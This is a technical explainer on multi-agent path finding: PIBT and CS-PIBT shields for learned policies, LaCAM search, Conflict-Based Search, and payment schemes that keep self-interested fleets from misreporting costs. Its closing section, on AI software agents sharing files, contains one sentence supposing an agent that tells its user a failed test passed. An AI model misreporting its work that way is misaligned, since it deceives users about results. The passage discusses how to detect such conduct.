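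*Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020) explains that an agent's priority rises at every step until the agent reaches its goal and then drops, so each agent still travelling eventually has the highest priority. Okumura and colleagues prove that every agent reaches its goal in finite time if every two neighbouring cells lie on a loop of at least three cells. A dead-end corridor does not meet this condition. Even where the condition holds, the agents may not all be at their goals at the same time, since one that has arrived may have to move away again, as C does.

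### Using a policy's ranking

CS-PIBT, the shield that Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues proposed, runs PIBT but ranks each agent's moves by the policy's probabilities instead of by distance. It can always try the most probable action first, or draw the order at random in proportion to the probabilities. If the policy gives up 55 percent and down 45 percent, the second method tries up before down 55 percent of the time. Random ordering solved more problems. Agents that always tried the most probable action first often moved back and forth between the same few cells.

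On a grid, CS-PIBT always has a valid joint move, however bad the policy is. The agents start in different cells, so they cannot collide if they all wait. PIBT also moves an agent out of its cell only after finding another cell for it, so an agent with nowhere to go can stay where it is.

### Robots that cannot wait on the spot

This argument fails for a vehicle that cannot stop within one step, because it may enter another robot's cell while braking. *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026) points out that staying put is a safe fallback only for a body without momentum.

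One solution is to plan for stopping in advance. *From Gridworlds to Warehouses* (2026) adapts PIBT to warehouse vehicles by replacing waiting in a cell with a stopping path. The adapted algorithm checks each new path against the stopping paths of lower-priority vehicles. If the new path crosses one, the vehicle whose stopping path is crossed inherits the priority and plans a different path.

Turning causes a different problem. In the example, if C faces left, it needs two quarter turns before it can drive into cell 4. PIBT assumes that C leaves cell 3 immediately, so B would collide with C. Tao, Yu and Hu (2026), in *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints*, solve this by separating reserving a cell from moving into it, so a robot can turn or wait before entering a cell it has reserved. Their method plans for up to 1,000 agents within seconds, but it needs extra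 rules to break deadlocks and stop agents from repeatedly pushing each other around.

For robots with more complicated dynamics, a valid joint move may not exist. *db-LaCAM* (Moldagalieva, Okumura and colleagues, 2025) replaces single steps with short precomputed movements that each robot can perform. Its version of PIBT returns failure if it finds no compatible combination, and a wider search then tries others. *db-LaCAM* planned for 50 robots in 20 seconds on a problem that two CBS-based planners failed to solve.

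### What changing the shield achieved in 2024

Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues tested CS-PIBT with two policies on a 32 by 32 grid with 10 percent obstacles. One was MAGAT, an existing neural network in which nearby agents exchange messages, and the other was a much smaller network without communication. The table gives the share of problems solved. A dash means the researchers did not run the test, because the method had already failed with fewer agents.

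| Agents | MAGAT, CS-Naive | MAGAT, CS-PIBT | Small policy, CS-Naive | Small policy, CS-PIBT | PIBT without a policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 90% | 100% | 0% | 92% | 98% |
| 100 | 42% | 97% | – | 88% | 98% |
| 200 | 0% | 59% | – | 59% | 83% |
| 300 | – | 0% | – | 0% | 55% |

The networks were identical in both conditions, so the improvement came entirely from the shield. The shield was also quick, taking 0.05 milliseconds per call for 200 agents in a fast implementation. But with 100 or more agents, PIBT without any policy did better than either learned policy. PIBT depended on accurate distances to the goal, and it failed when these contained errors of up to 10 percent. MAGAT was unaffected because it does not use these distances.

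Later that year, Veerapaneni, Jakobsson and colleagues (2024), in *Work Smarter Not Harder*, trained a small network to imitate a conventional planner. Training on their smallest dataset took 4 minutes, and with CS-PIBT the resulting network solved about as many problems as the same network trained on more than 100 times as many examples. It also clearly outperformed EPH, a reinforcement-learning policy that took 20 hours to train. With CS-Naive, none of the versions did well on most maps.

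The researchers suspected that their network had learned little about coordination. Its success rates closely followed those of plain PIBT, and any network that only favors the shortest route will reproduce PIBT when combined with CS-PIBT. They therefore recommended that every test of a policy with this shield include a comparison with plain PIBT. The most common remaining failure was an agent parked at its goal and blocking another agent, and avoiding this requires planning further ahead.

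Newer policies have overtaken the 2024 network with the same shield, so the quality of the policy still matters even when the shield is good. In *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Jain, Okumura and colleagues (2026) ran several policies with CS-PIBT on 3,456 problems. The 2024 network solved 36 percent. MAGAT+, an improved version of MAGAT that trained for about 100 hours, solved 92 percent, as did one version of MAPF-GPT, a larger model trained on far more data.

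### Crediting the shield or the policy

In *Learning to Communicate Locally for Large-Scale Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (May 2026), Vyaltsev, Sagirova and colleagues object to the routine use of CS-PIBT in tests. They argue that it changes the agents' chosen actions, which makes it hard to tell how good the policy is. They also consider it centralised and so unsuitable for testing policies meant to work without a central program. Veerapaneni, Wang and colleagues consider it decentralised, because only agents whose moves conflict need to coordinate.

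Results from October 2026 support the first objection. In *Map-Distribution Mixture-of-Experts for Multi-Agent Pathfinding*, Suzuki and Okumura (2026) tested policies with and without CS-PIBT on the same 2,800 problems. The policies included HMAGAT (another successor to MAGAT), MAPF-GPT-DDG (a refined version of MAPF-GPT), and ReCAT (their own design).

| Policy | With CS-PIBT | Without CS-PIBT | Difference in percentage points |
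|---|---|---|---|
| HMAGAT | 80.1% | 37.4% | 42.7 |
| MAPF-GPT-DDG | 80.2% | 55.0% | 25.2 |
| MAGAT, 485,000 parameters | 78.4% | 62.4% | 16.0 |
| ReCAT, 782,000 parameters | 94.9% | 85.6% | 9.3 |

HMAGAT solved slightly more problems than MAGAT when both used CS-PIBT, but far fewer when neither did. A researcher who saw only one of these results could draw the wrong conclusion about which policy had learned more. ReCAT solved the most problems in both cases, so its lead does not depend on the shield.

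CS-PIBT can also make a policy perform worse. Vyaltsev and colleagues found that, when there were few agents, the largest version of MAPF-GPT solved fewer maze problems with the shield than without it. They suggest this happens because the model takes an agent's previous actions as input. When the shield replaces an action, that history no longer resembles the sequences in the training data, and the model's next choice may be worse. Training with the shield active could reduce this mismatch. Suzuki and Okumura did so in the last stage of training ReCAT, though they did not test this explanation.

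Even the tests without CS-PIBT relied on a shield, because the simulator replaced colliding moves with waits, as CS-Naive does. Vyaltsev and colleagues' policy, LC-MAPF, solved every problem with 128 agents on a warehouse map but averaged 227 collisions per problem. With 192 agents, it solved 94 percent and averaged 1,175 collisions. Each run lasted at most 128 steps, so something in a real warehouse with 192 agents would have to block an average of at least nine collisions per step.

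The dispute is therefore about how many agents arrive, not about safety. With either shield, the shield alone prevents collisions, since every policy in these tests proposed moves that would have caused some. An operator choosing a complete system can use the success rate with the intended shield. Researchers comparing policies need the results with both shields and the result for plain PIBT.

### Searching beyond the next step

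CS-PIBT can still leave agents in a deadlock or livelock. LaCAM, a search algorithm that Okumura (2022), in *LaCAM*, built around PIBT, removes this weakness by planning the whole journey. It searches through arrangements, each of which specifies the positions of all agents:

1. LaCAM starts with a stack that contains only the starting arrangement.
2. It takes the arrangement on top of the stack and calls PIBT for a joint move.
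3. If the move leads to a new arrangement, LaCAM puts that on top of the stack and continues from there.
4. If the move leads to an arrangement it has already seen, LaCAM keeps the current one and adds a requirement, such as "agent 1 must move to cell 5 next". PIBT then has to find a different joint move.
5. LaCAM discards an arrangement only after trying every possible joint move from it. It stops when it reaches the arrangement with every agent at its goal, or when the stack is empty.

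A CBS constraint bars an agent from a place, whereas a LaCAM requirement sends an agent to one. The agents can be arranged in only a finite number of ways, so LaCAM either finds a plan or correctly reports that none exists. In the earlier corridor with a passing bay, two robots have 42 possible arrangements, and LaCAM would eventually try one that puts a robot in the bay. Without the bay, LaCAM would stop after at most 30 arrangements, whereas ordinary CBS would keep searching forever.

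With many agents, the search guided by PIBT usually reaches the goal after examining only a tiny fraction of the arrangements. Okumura reports that LaCAM solved every problem with 400 agents on a 32 by 32 grid with 20 percent obstacles, in a median time of 1 second. On six small but difficult problems, PIBT alone solved none, a bounded-suboptimal version of CBS solved three, and LaCAM solved all six.

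A learned policy can replace the distances in LaCAM without weakening the guarantee, because it only changes the order in which the search tries joint moves. In the 2024 experiments, this raised MAGAT's success rate with 200 agents from 59 to 87 percent, and the small policy's rate with 300 agents from 0 to 89 percent. LaCAM with ordinary distances solved every problem in both cases, so on this evidence there was little reason to include a policy.

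Jain and colleagues changed this with LaGAT, which combines LaCAM with MAGAT+. They trained the network on 21,000 general problems, then on 1,000 problems from the map where it would be used. They also added a check for deadlocks. If an agent that is not at its goal returns to a recent position with the same neighbours, the search goes back to the earlier arrangement and ranks that agent's moves by distance instead of by the policy. The search does this at most once per agent in each arrangement, so it still finds a plan if one exists.

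On small, crowded maps with many obstacles, LaGAT found much better plans than lacam3, a leading conventional version of LaCAM. LaGAT took longer to find its first plan, but its plans were still better after both programs had run for 30 seconds. On a large, open map, its first plans were slightly worse than those of lacam3. Removing the policy but keeping the search made LaGAT's plans worse. This is clearer evidence that a policy contributes than a success rate with CS-PIBT, because the rest of the system stayed the same.

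LaCAM and LaGAT respond more slowly than a one-step shield because the agents normally wait for a complete plan. A planner can instead keep moving agents one step at a time but remember where they got stuck. Veerapaneni's thesis describes a single-step version of CBS that adds penalties for groups of congested agents so that they try other moves. It still guarantees that the agents eventually arrive, and it solved some small, crowded problems that full-length CBS did not solve within a minute.

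### When a one-step shield is preferable to CBS

With hundreds or thousands of agents on a shared grid, a one-step shield is usually more practical than CBS. *Anytime Single-Step MAPF Planning with Anytime PIBT* (2025) reports that PIBT runs in under a millisecond for hundreds of agents. In Suzuki and Okumura's largest test, with 100,000 agents, the policies and a slow implementation of CS-PIBT together took 7 to 11 seconds per step. CBS with black-box planners sometimes needed more than two minutes for ten robots or fewer.

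The shield also responds sooner when something changes. If a robot stalls or a corridor closes, the next joint move can start from the robots' actual positions, whereas CBS has to search for a new plan. However, all robots must finish one step before any begins the next. In a trial of LC-MAPF with three real robots, none could drive on until all three had turned in the right direction.

CBS is more suitable when the planners return only finished paths. CS-PIBT needs a ranking of every move at every step, and its better version also needs the probabilities. A diffusion model that generates a whole path does not supply these, and a manufacturer may not want to disclose them. Robots of different sizes and speeds may also have no common grid or time step. The plan() interface avoids both problems.

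If every robot must reach its goal, a one-step shield is not enough unless testing has shown that deadlocks are rare on the given map and task, or robots can safely wait for help. CBS gets every robot to its goal if it finds a plan and the robots follow it. If the robots share a grid and the coordinator has their rankings, LaCAM offers the same assurance for far more robots.

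## Self-interested agents and conflicts other than collisions

CBS uses the costs that planners report to choose which robots wait or take detours. Sharon and colleagues could rely on those costs because they assumed fully collaborative agents. Competing manufacturers have a reason to misreport them, since a robot that always goes first finishes sooner.

### A planner that exaggerates its costs

In the two-mouse example, each mouse has a path of cost 3 and can give way at a true cost of 4. The table shows how ordinary CBS responds to three answers mouse 1 might give when constrained.

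| Mouse 1's answer | Total if mouse 1 gives way | Total if mouse 2 gives way | Who gives way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost 4 (true) | 4 + 3 = 7 | 3 + 4 = 7 | Mouse 1, because CBS takes the older node in a tie |
| Cost 10 | 10 + 3 = 13 | 3 + 4 = 7 | Mouse 2 |
| No path found | CBS discards this node | 3 + 4 = 7 | Mouse 2 |

Here the lie only moves the delay from one mouse to the other, but a lie can also raise the total cost. If mouse 2 could give way only by a detour that costs 9, CBS would compare totals of 13 and 12 and send mouse 2 on the detour, although the true totals are 7 and 12.

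A planner can gain the same advantage through its choice of units. Veerapaneni and colleagues let each planner use its own cost function, and CBS adds up the results. If mouse 1's planner counts in tenths of a step, it reports 30 for its free path and 40 for giving way. The total is then 40 + 3 = 43 if mouse 1 waits and 30 + 4 = 34 if mouse 2 waits, so CBS makes mouse 2 wait.

The coordinator could avoid both problems by calculating costs itself, for instance from arrival times. Mouse 1 could still return a deliberately slow path of ten steps, but it might then have to follow it. A false "no path found" is less risky and harder to expose. Learned planners often genuinely fail to find a path, so a coordinator that cannot inspect the planner cannot tell a refusal from a failure.

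Greedy CBS, which Veerapaneni and colleagues used in their experiments, is less sensitive to false costs because it compares costs only between nodes with the same number of conflicts. In the mouse example, neither child node has conflicts, so the lie still works. Refusals also work under either version, but if both mice refuse, CBS can't find a plan.

False costs do not make a returned plan unsafe, because none of the five premises involves cost. False volumes can. A robot that overstates its width only leaves less room for the others, but one that understates it may be routed through gaps that are too narrow and hit something. Operators who care only about safety can therefore ignore false costs, but not false volumes or robots that accept a plan and then drive their preferred route.

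### Making honesty pay

In mechanism design, a branch of economics, researchers look for rules under which self-interested participants do best by telling the truth. *Scalable Mechanism Design for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Friedrich, Zhang et al., 2024) combines CBS with Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payments. Each agent reports what arriving is worth to it and what each step costs it. CBS finds the best plan for these reports, and each agent pays for the loss its presence causes the others.

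Suppose each step costs mouse 1 €1 and mouse 2 €3. If both are honest, mouse 1 waits, and mouse 2 pays €1 for the delay. If mouse 1 claims that a step costs it €5, mouse 2 waits instead, and mouse 1 pays €3 to avoid a delay that would have cost it €1. Its payment depends on the other agents' reports, so mouse 1 cannot lower it by lying about its own costs.

To compute the payments, the coordinator must run CBS once with all the agents and once with each agent left out, so ten agents require eleven searches. The searches can run in parallel, but each must find an optimal plan. If the search only approximates the optimum, as with greedy CBS or learned planners, agents can again profit from lying.

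Friedrich and colleagues restore truthfulness to faster methods by fixing the set of possible plans before looking at the reported costs. One of their mechanisms draws 100 random priority orders, plans for the agents in each order, and chooses the best resulting plan according to the reports. In tests with up to thousands of agents, this gave better results than a single random order, and most payments were zero or very small.

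The mechanism would be hard to use with black-box planners. Trying 100 orderings of ten robots takes 1,000 planner calls, or about 83 minutes if each call takes 5 seconds and they run one after another. Friedrich and colleagues' central program also calculates every path itself on a known map, whereas a black-box planner could reject some requests and so change the set of plans that was supposed to be fixed.

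In *Paying for Space*, Chakrabarti and Dixit (2026) leave more of the planning to the agents. Their central program gives each aircraft its own region of air at every moment of a landing, and the aircraft plans a path inside that region. In 70 simulated cases with three aircraft, one aircraft overstated its costs a hundredfold. On average, it benefited from lying when there were no VCG-style payments, but did better by being honest when there were. Even with the payments, lying still helped in some cases because the program only approximates the best allocation. The central calculation took 147 seconds for three aircraft and 924 seconds for five.

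Even when agents report truthfully, the plan with the lowest total cost may be unfair, for example by delaying the same robot every time. *Fairness Driven Multi-Agent Path Finding Problem* (Anand, Ali and Banerjee, 2026) introduces Fair-CBS, which continues searching after its first valid plan to collect more. An agent's welfare is the value of arriving minus the cost of travel, and Fair-CBS keeps only the plans in which the agents' welfare differs by no more than a chosen limit. It then applies two further fairness tests and returns the remaining plan with the highest total welfare.

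Anand and colleagues state that Fair-CBS finds a fair plan if one exists, but they assume in their proof that every valid plan appears somewhere in the constraint tree. For example, two agents that never meet might have welfares of 0.9 and 0.5 when the permitted difference is 0.1. Making the first agent wait could make the plan fair, but the root contains no conflict, so the search creates no child nodes and ends without a plan. The method is also slow, taking between 0.6 and 34.6 seconds on an empty 16 by 16 grid.

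Anand and colleagues add payments that are meant to make honesty each agent's best strategy. However, their fairness tests use the reported costs, so a false report can change which plans pass. Friedrich and colleagues' condition rules out this kind of influence, so honesty may not be the best strategy under the combined method.

### How robot fleets negotiate

Open-RMF, free software for coordinating fleets from different vendors, already lets operators keep their own planners. OSRF's *RMF Core Overview* describes a shared schedule that every fleet manager must update with its robots' intended routes. The schedule program looks for conflicts and notifies the fleets involved. Each fleet submits the route it prefers, along with routes that would accommodate the others. A program called the judge, installed by the company that set up the system, then chooses a combination of the submitted routes.

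The default judge treats all robots as equal and picks the combination with the smallest total delay, according to OSRF's *Frequently Asked Questions*. A fleet that cannot accommodate another's proposal rejects it and supplies a set of routes it could follow, usually 10 to 200. The other fleet must then find a route compatible with at least one of these. The set gives that fleet much more information than CBS gets from "no path found". But the judge compares only the routes it receives, so a fleet could still gain by offering only slow alternatives.

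ROS's *Class RobotUpdateHandle::Stubbornness* documents an Open-RMF setting that stops a robot from accommodating other schedules, intended for cases such as a robot under remote control. According to Open-RMF's *Class StubbornNegotiator*, a stubborn robot can also list the waits it would accept and request extra time margins. The setting does little harm if few robots use it. OSRF allows at most one fleet in a shared space that reports its movements but accepts no commands, because two such fleets would make deadlocks nearly impossible to avoid.

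*Traffic Management Interfaces for the Next Generation* proposes a redesign of Open-RMF that moves more of the work to a central planning program. Robots that must follow their own path can declare it, and the program plans around them. Other robots receive a changing safe zone in which their own navigation software can steer them freely. Like the aircraft regions of Chakrabarti and Dixit, these zones reserve space without fixing the exact path, which would suit a learned policy that reacts to its surroundings.

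### How drone operators share the sky

Drone traffic systems check flight plans against each other before take-off, a step called strategic deconfliction. *UTM Performance Under Stressing Scenarios* (Jessen, 2025) describes a design in which several companies, called service suppliers, each handle their own customers' flights. A supplier checks each new flight against all the flights in a shared record and accepts it only if there is no conflict. If the record changes during the check, the supplier has to start again, so the first supplier to finish its check gets the airspace.

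This rule needs no payments, and operators have no reason to lie about their costs because they never have to report them. Friedrich and colleagues report that EU rules for drone airspace use it. However, it rewards operators who file quickly. In Jessen's simulation, a sudden airspace restriction forced 40 planned flights to file again at almost the same time, and one supplier's flight was always rejected until the rival supplier's connection became slower. Filing date can matter too. *Optimization-Guided Exploration of Advanced Air Mobility Congestion Management Strategies with Stochastic Demands* (2025) cites research in which some drone fleets were delayed more than others depending on when they filed their plans.

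The repeated checks also take time, and the slower ones took nearly 30 seconds when the 40 flights filed within 30 seconds. A drone already in the air had 60 seconds to get a new plan accepted before it had to declare an emergency procedure, so a slow check could use up nearly half of that time.

The three systems divide the work as follows.

| | CBS with black-box planners | Open-RMF negotiation | Strategic deconfliction of drones |
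|---|---|---|---|
| Who plans | Each robot's planner | Each fleet's manager | Each operator or its supplier |
| Who checks | The coordinator | The shared schedule | The supplier that files the flight |
| Who gives way | Normally the robot whose delay produces the lowest reported total | By default, whoever can do so with the least total delay | Whoever completes the check later |
| What the system enforces | The coordinator returns only plans without conflicts | Anything from full control of routes to no control, depending on the fleet | Suppliers reject flights that conflict with accepted ones |

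In aviation, regulators can add enforcement that the software lacks. In the United States, a proposed rule called Part 146 would certify companies that provide strategic deconfliction (Smith, *FAA Part 146*). The FAA, the US aviation regulator, has also proposed Part 108, which would give drones flying beyond their operator's sight right of way over crewed aircraft, with exceptions such as for aircraft that broadcast their position. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported on December 3 that the final version of Part 108 was still under federal review.

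### What else can count as a conflict

Chakravarty's *Open-RMF and the Challenge of Resource Contention in Large-Scale Robot Fleets* lists things other than floor space that robots compete for: lifts, chargers, parking spots, tool heads and carts. In one example, one robot can use either of two charging stations and another can use only the second. A reservation program that receives both robots' options can send the first robot to the first station, leaving the second station free for the other robot.

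CBS can handle conflicts other than collisions because its upper level does not depend on why two agents are incompatible. Combrink and colleagues define a conflict as any unacceptable joint state of two agents, and give rotor wash, jet blast and aircraft wake as examples. Their proofs require only that each reported conflict is real and that the constraints resolve it.

Suppose an aircraft's wake makes a vertex *v* unsafe for two steps after the aircraft passes through. If aircraft A is at *v* at step 5 and aircraft B is there at step 7, they conflict even though they are never close together. One child node bars A from *v* at step 5, and the other bars B from *v* at step 7. Every safe plan satisfies at least one of these constraints, so the split excludes no safe plan, as with a collision.

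Combrink and colleagues consider only conflicts between two agents. They exclude, for instance, a case where two drones together push down enough air to endanger a third, but neither would alone. The same problem arises when three 200-kilogram robots enter a lift that carries 500 kilograms. Any two can ride together, so a program that checks only pairs does not detect the overload.

CBS could be extended to this case on a grid. The program would add up the weights in the lift at each step and, if they exceeded the limit, create three child nodes, each barring one of the three robots from the lift at that step. Every safe plan keeps at least one of them out of the lift then, so at least one child still allows that plan. Detection is difficult when no simple sum is available. Fifty robots form 1,225 pairs but 19,600 groups of three, and the program needs a rule that identifies the dangerous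 ones.

Joint tasks are harder to handle as conflicts. Two robots carrying a table must stay the same distance apart all the way. Any other distance formally counts as a conflict, but planners working separately would produce one at almost every moment. A robot also can't learn from CBS constraints where its partner will be. Veerapaneni and colleagues therefore limit their protocol to independent tasks, except within groups that share one planner.

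### Software agents that share files, accounts and budgets

The same conditions can be applied to computer programs such as AI agents that edit documents and make purchases. Neither Combrink and colleagues nor Veerapaneni and colleagues tested CBS on such agents, so what follows is inferred from their conditions.

Among conflicts other than collisions, those over files fit Conflict-Based Search best. Suppose agents A and B both plan to edit a spreadsheet at 10:03, and agents reserve files by the minute. One child node bars A from the file at 10:03 and the other bars B, so the barred agent edits it at another time or does something else first. Two agents that only read the file do not conflict. An account that allows one user at a time works the same way.

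Plans are easier to enforce on software agents than on robots, because a file server can reject any edit that an agent has not reserved. An agent that departs from its plan then gets an error message, while a robot may hit something. Agents seldom know how long a task will take, but the server can keep them in the planned order by letting each one start when the previous one finishes, as an action dependency graph does for robots.

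A shared budget is like the lift. If three agents share €100 and each plans to spend €40, any two of them stay within the limit, but all three together exceed it. The operator can avoid having to compare their plans by giving each agent a fixed share, such as €33, but then one agent may run out of money while another has some left.

The need to plan in advance is a more serious obstacle. An agent that must read one file to learn which others to change cannot list them beforehand. It could reserve every file it might touch, but this would keep other agents waiting.

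Some conflicts also cannot be detected from a list of files. Suppose agent A renames a function in one file while agent B adds a line in another that uses the old name. The reservations do not overlap, but the program no longer works. CBS could in principle handle this conflict between two agents if a detector ran both changes together and turned the failure into constraints, such as "A may not rename this function" and "B may not use the old name".

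Deception and harmful content do not fit this scheme. An agent that tells its user that a failed test passed, or writes a fraudulent email, might use only its own files and accounts, so there is no second agent to compare it with. Rescheduling the action would not help either. Preventing such actions requires a check that can recognise lies and fraud in what the agent writes.

CBS misses unforeseen side effects for a different reason, which is that it checks only what agents have declared. It finds the conflict if one agent plans to delete old records that another has declared it will read, but not if the records are needed for a report that nobody has scheduled yet.
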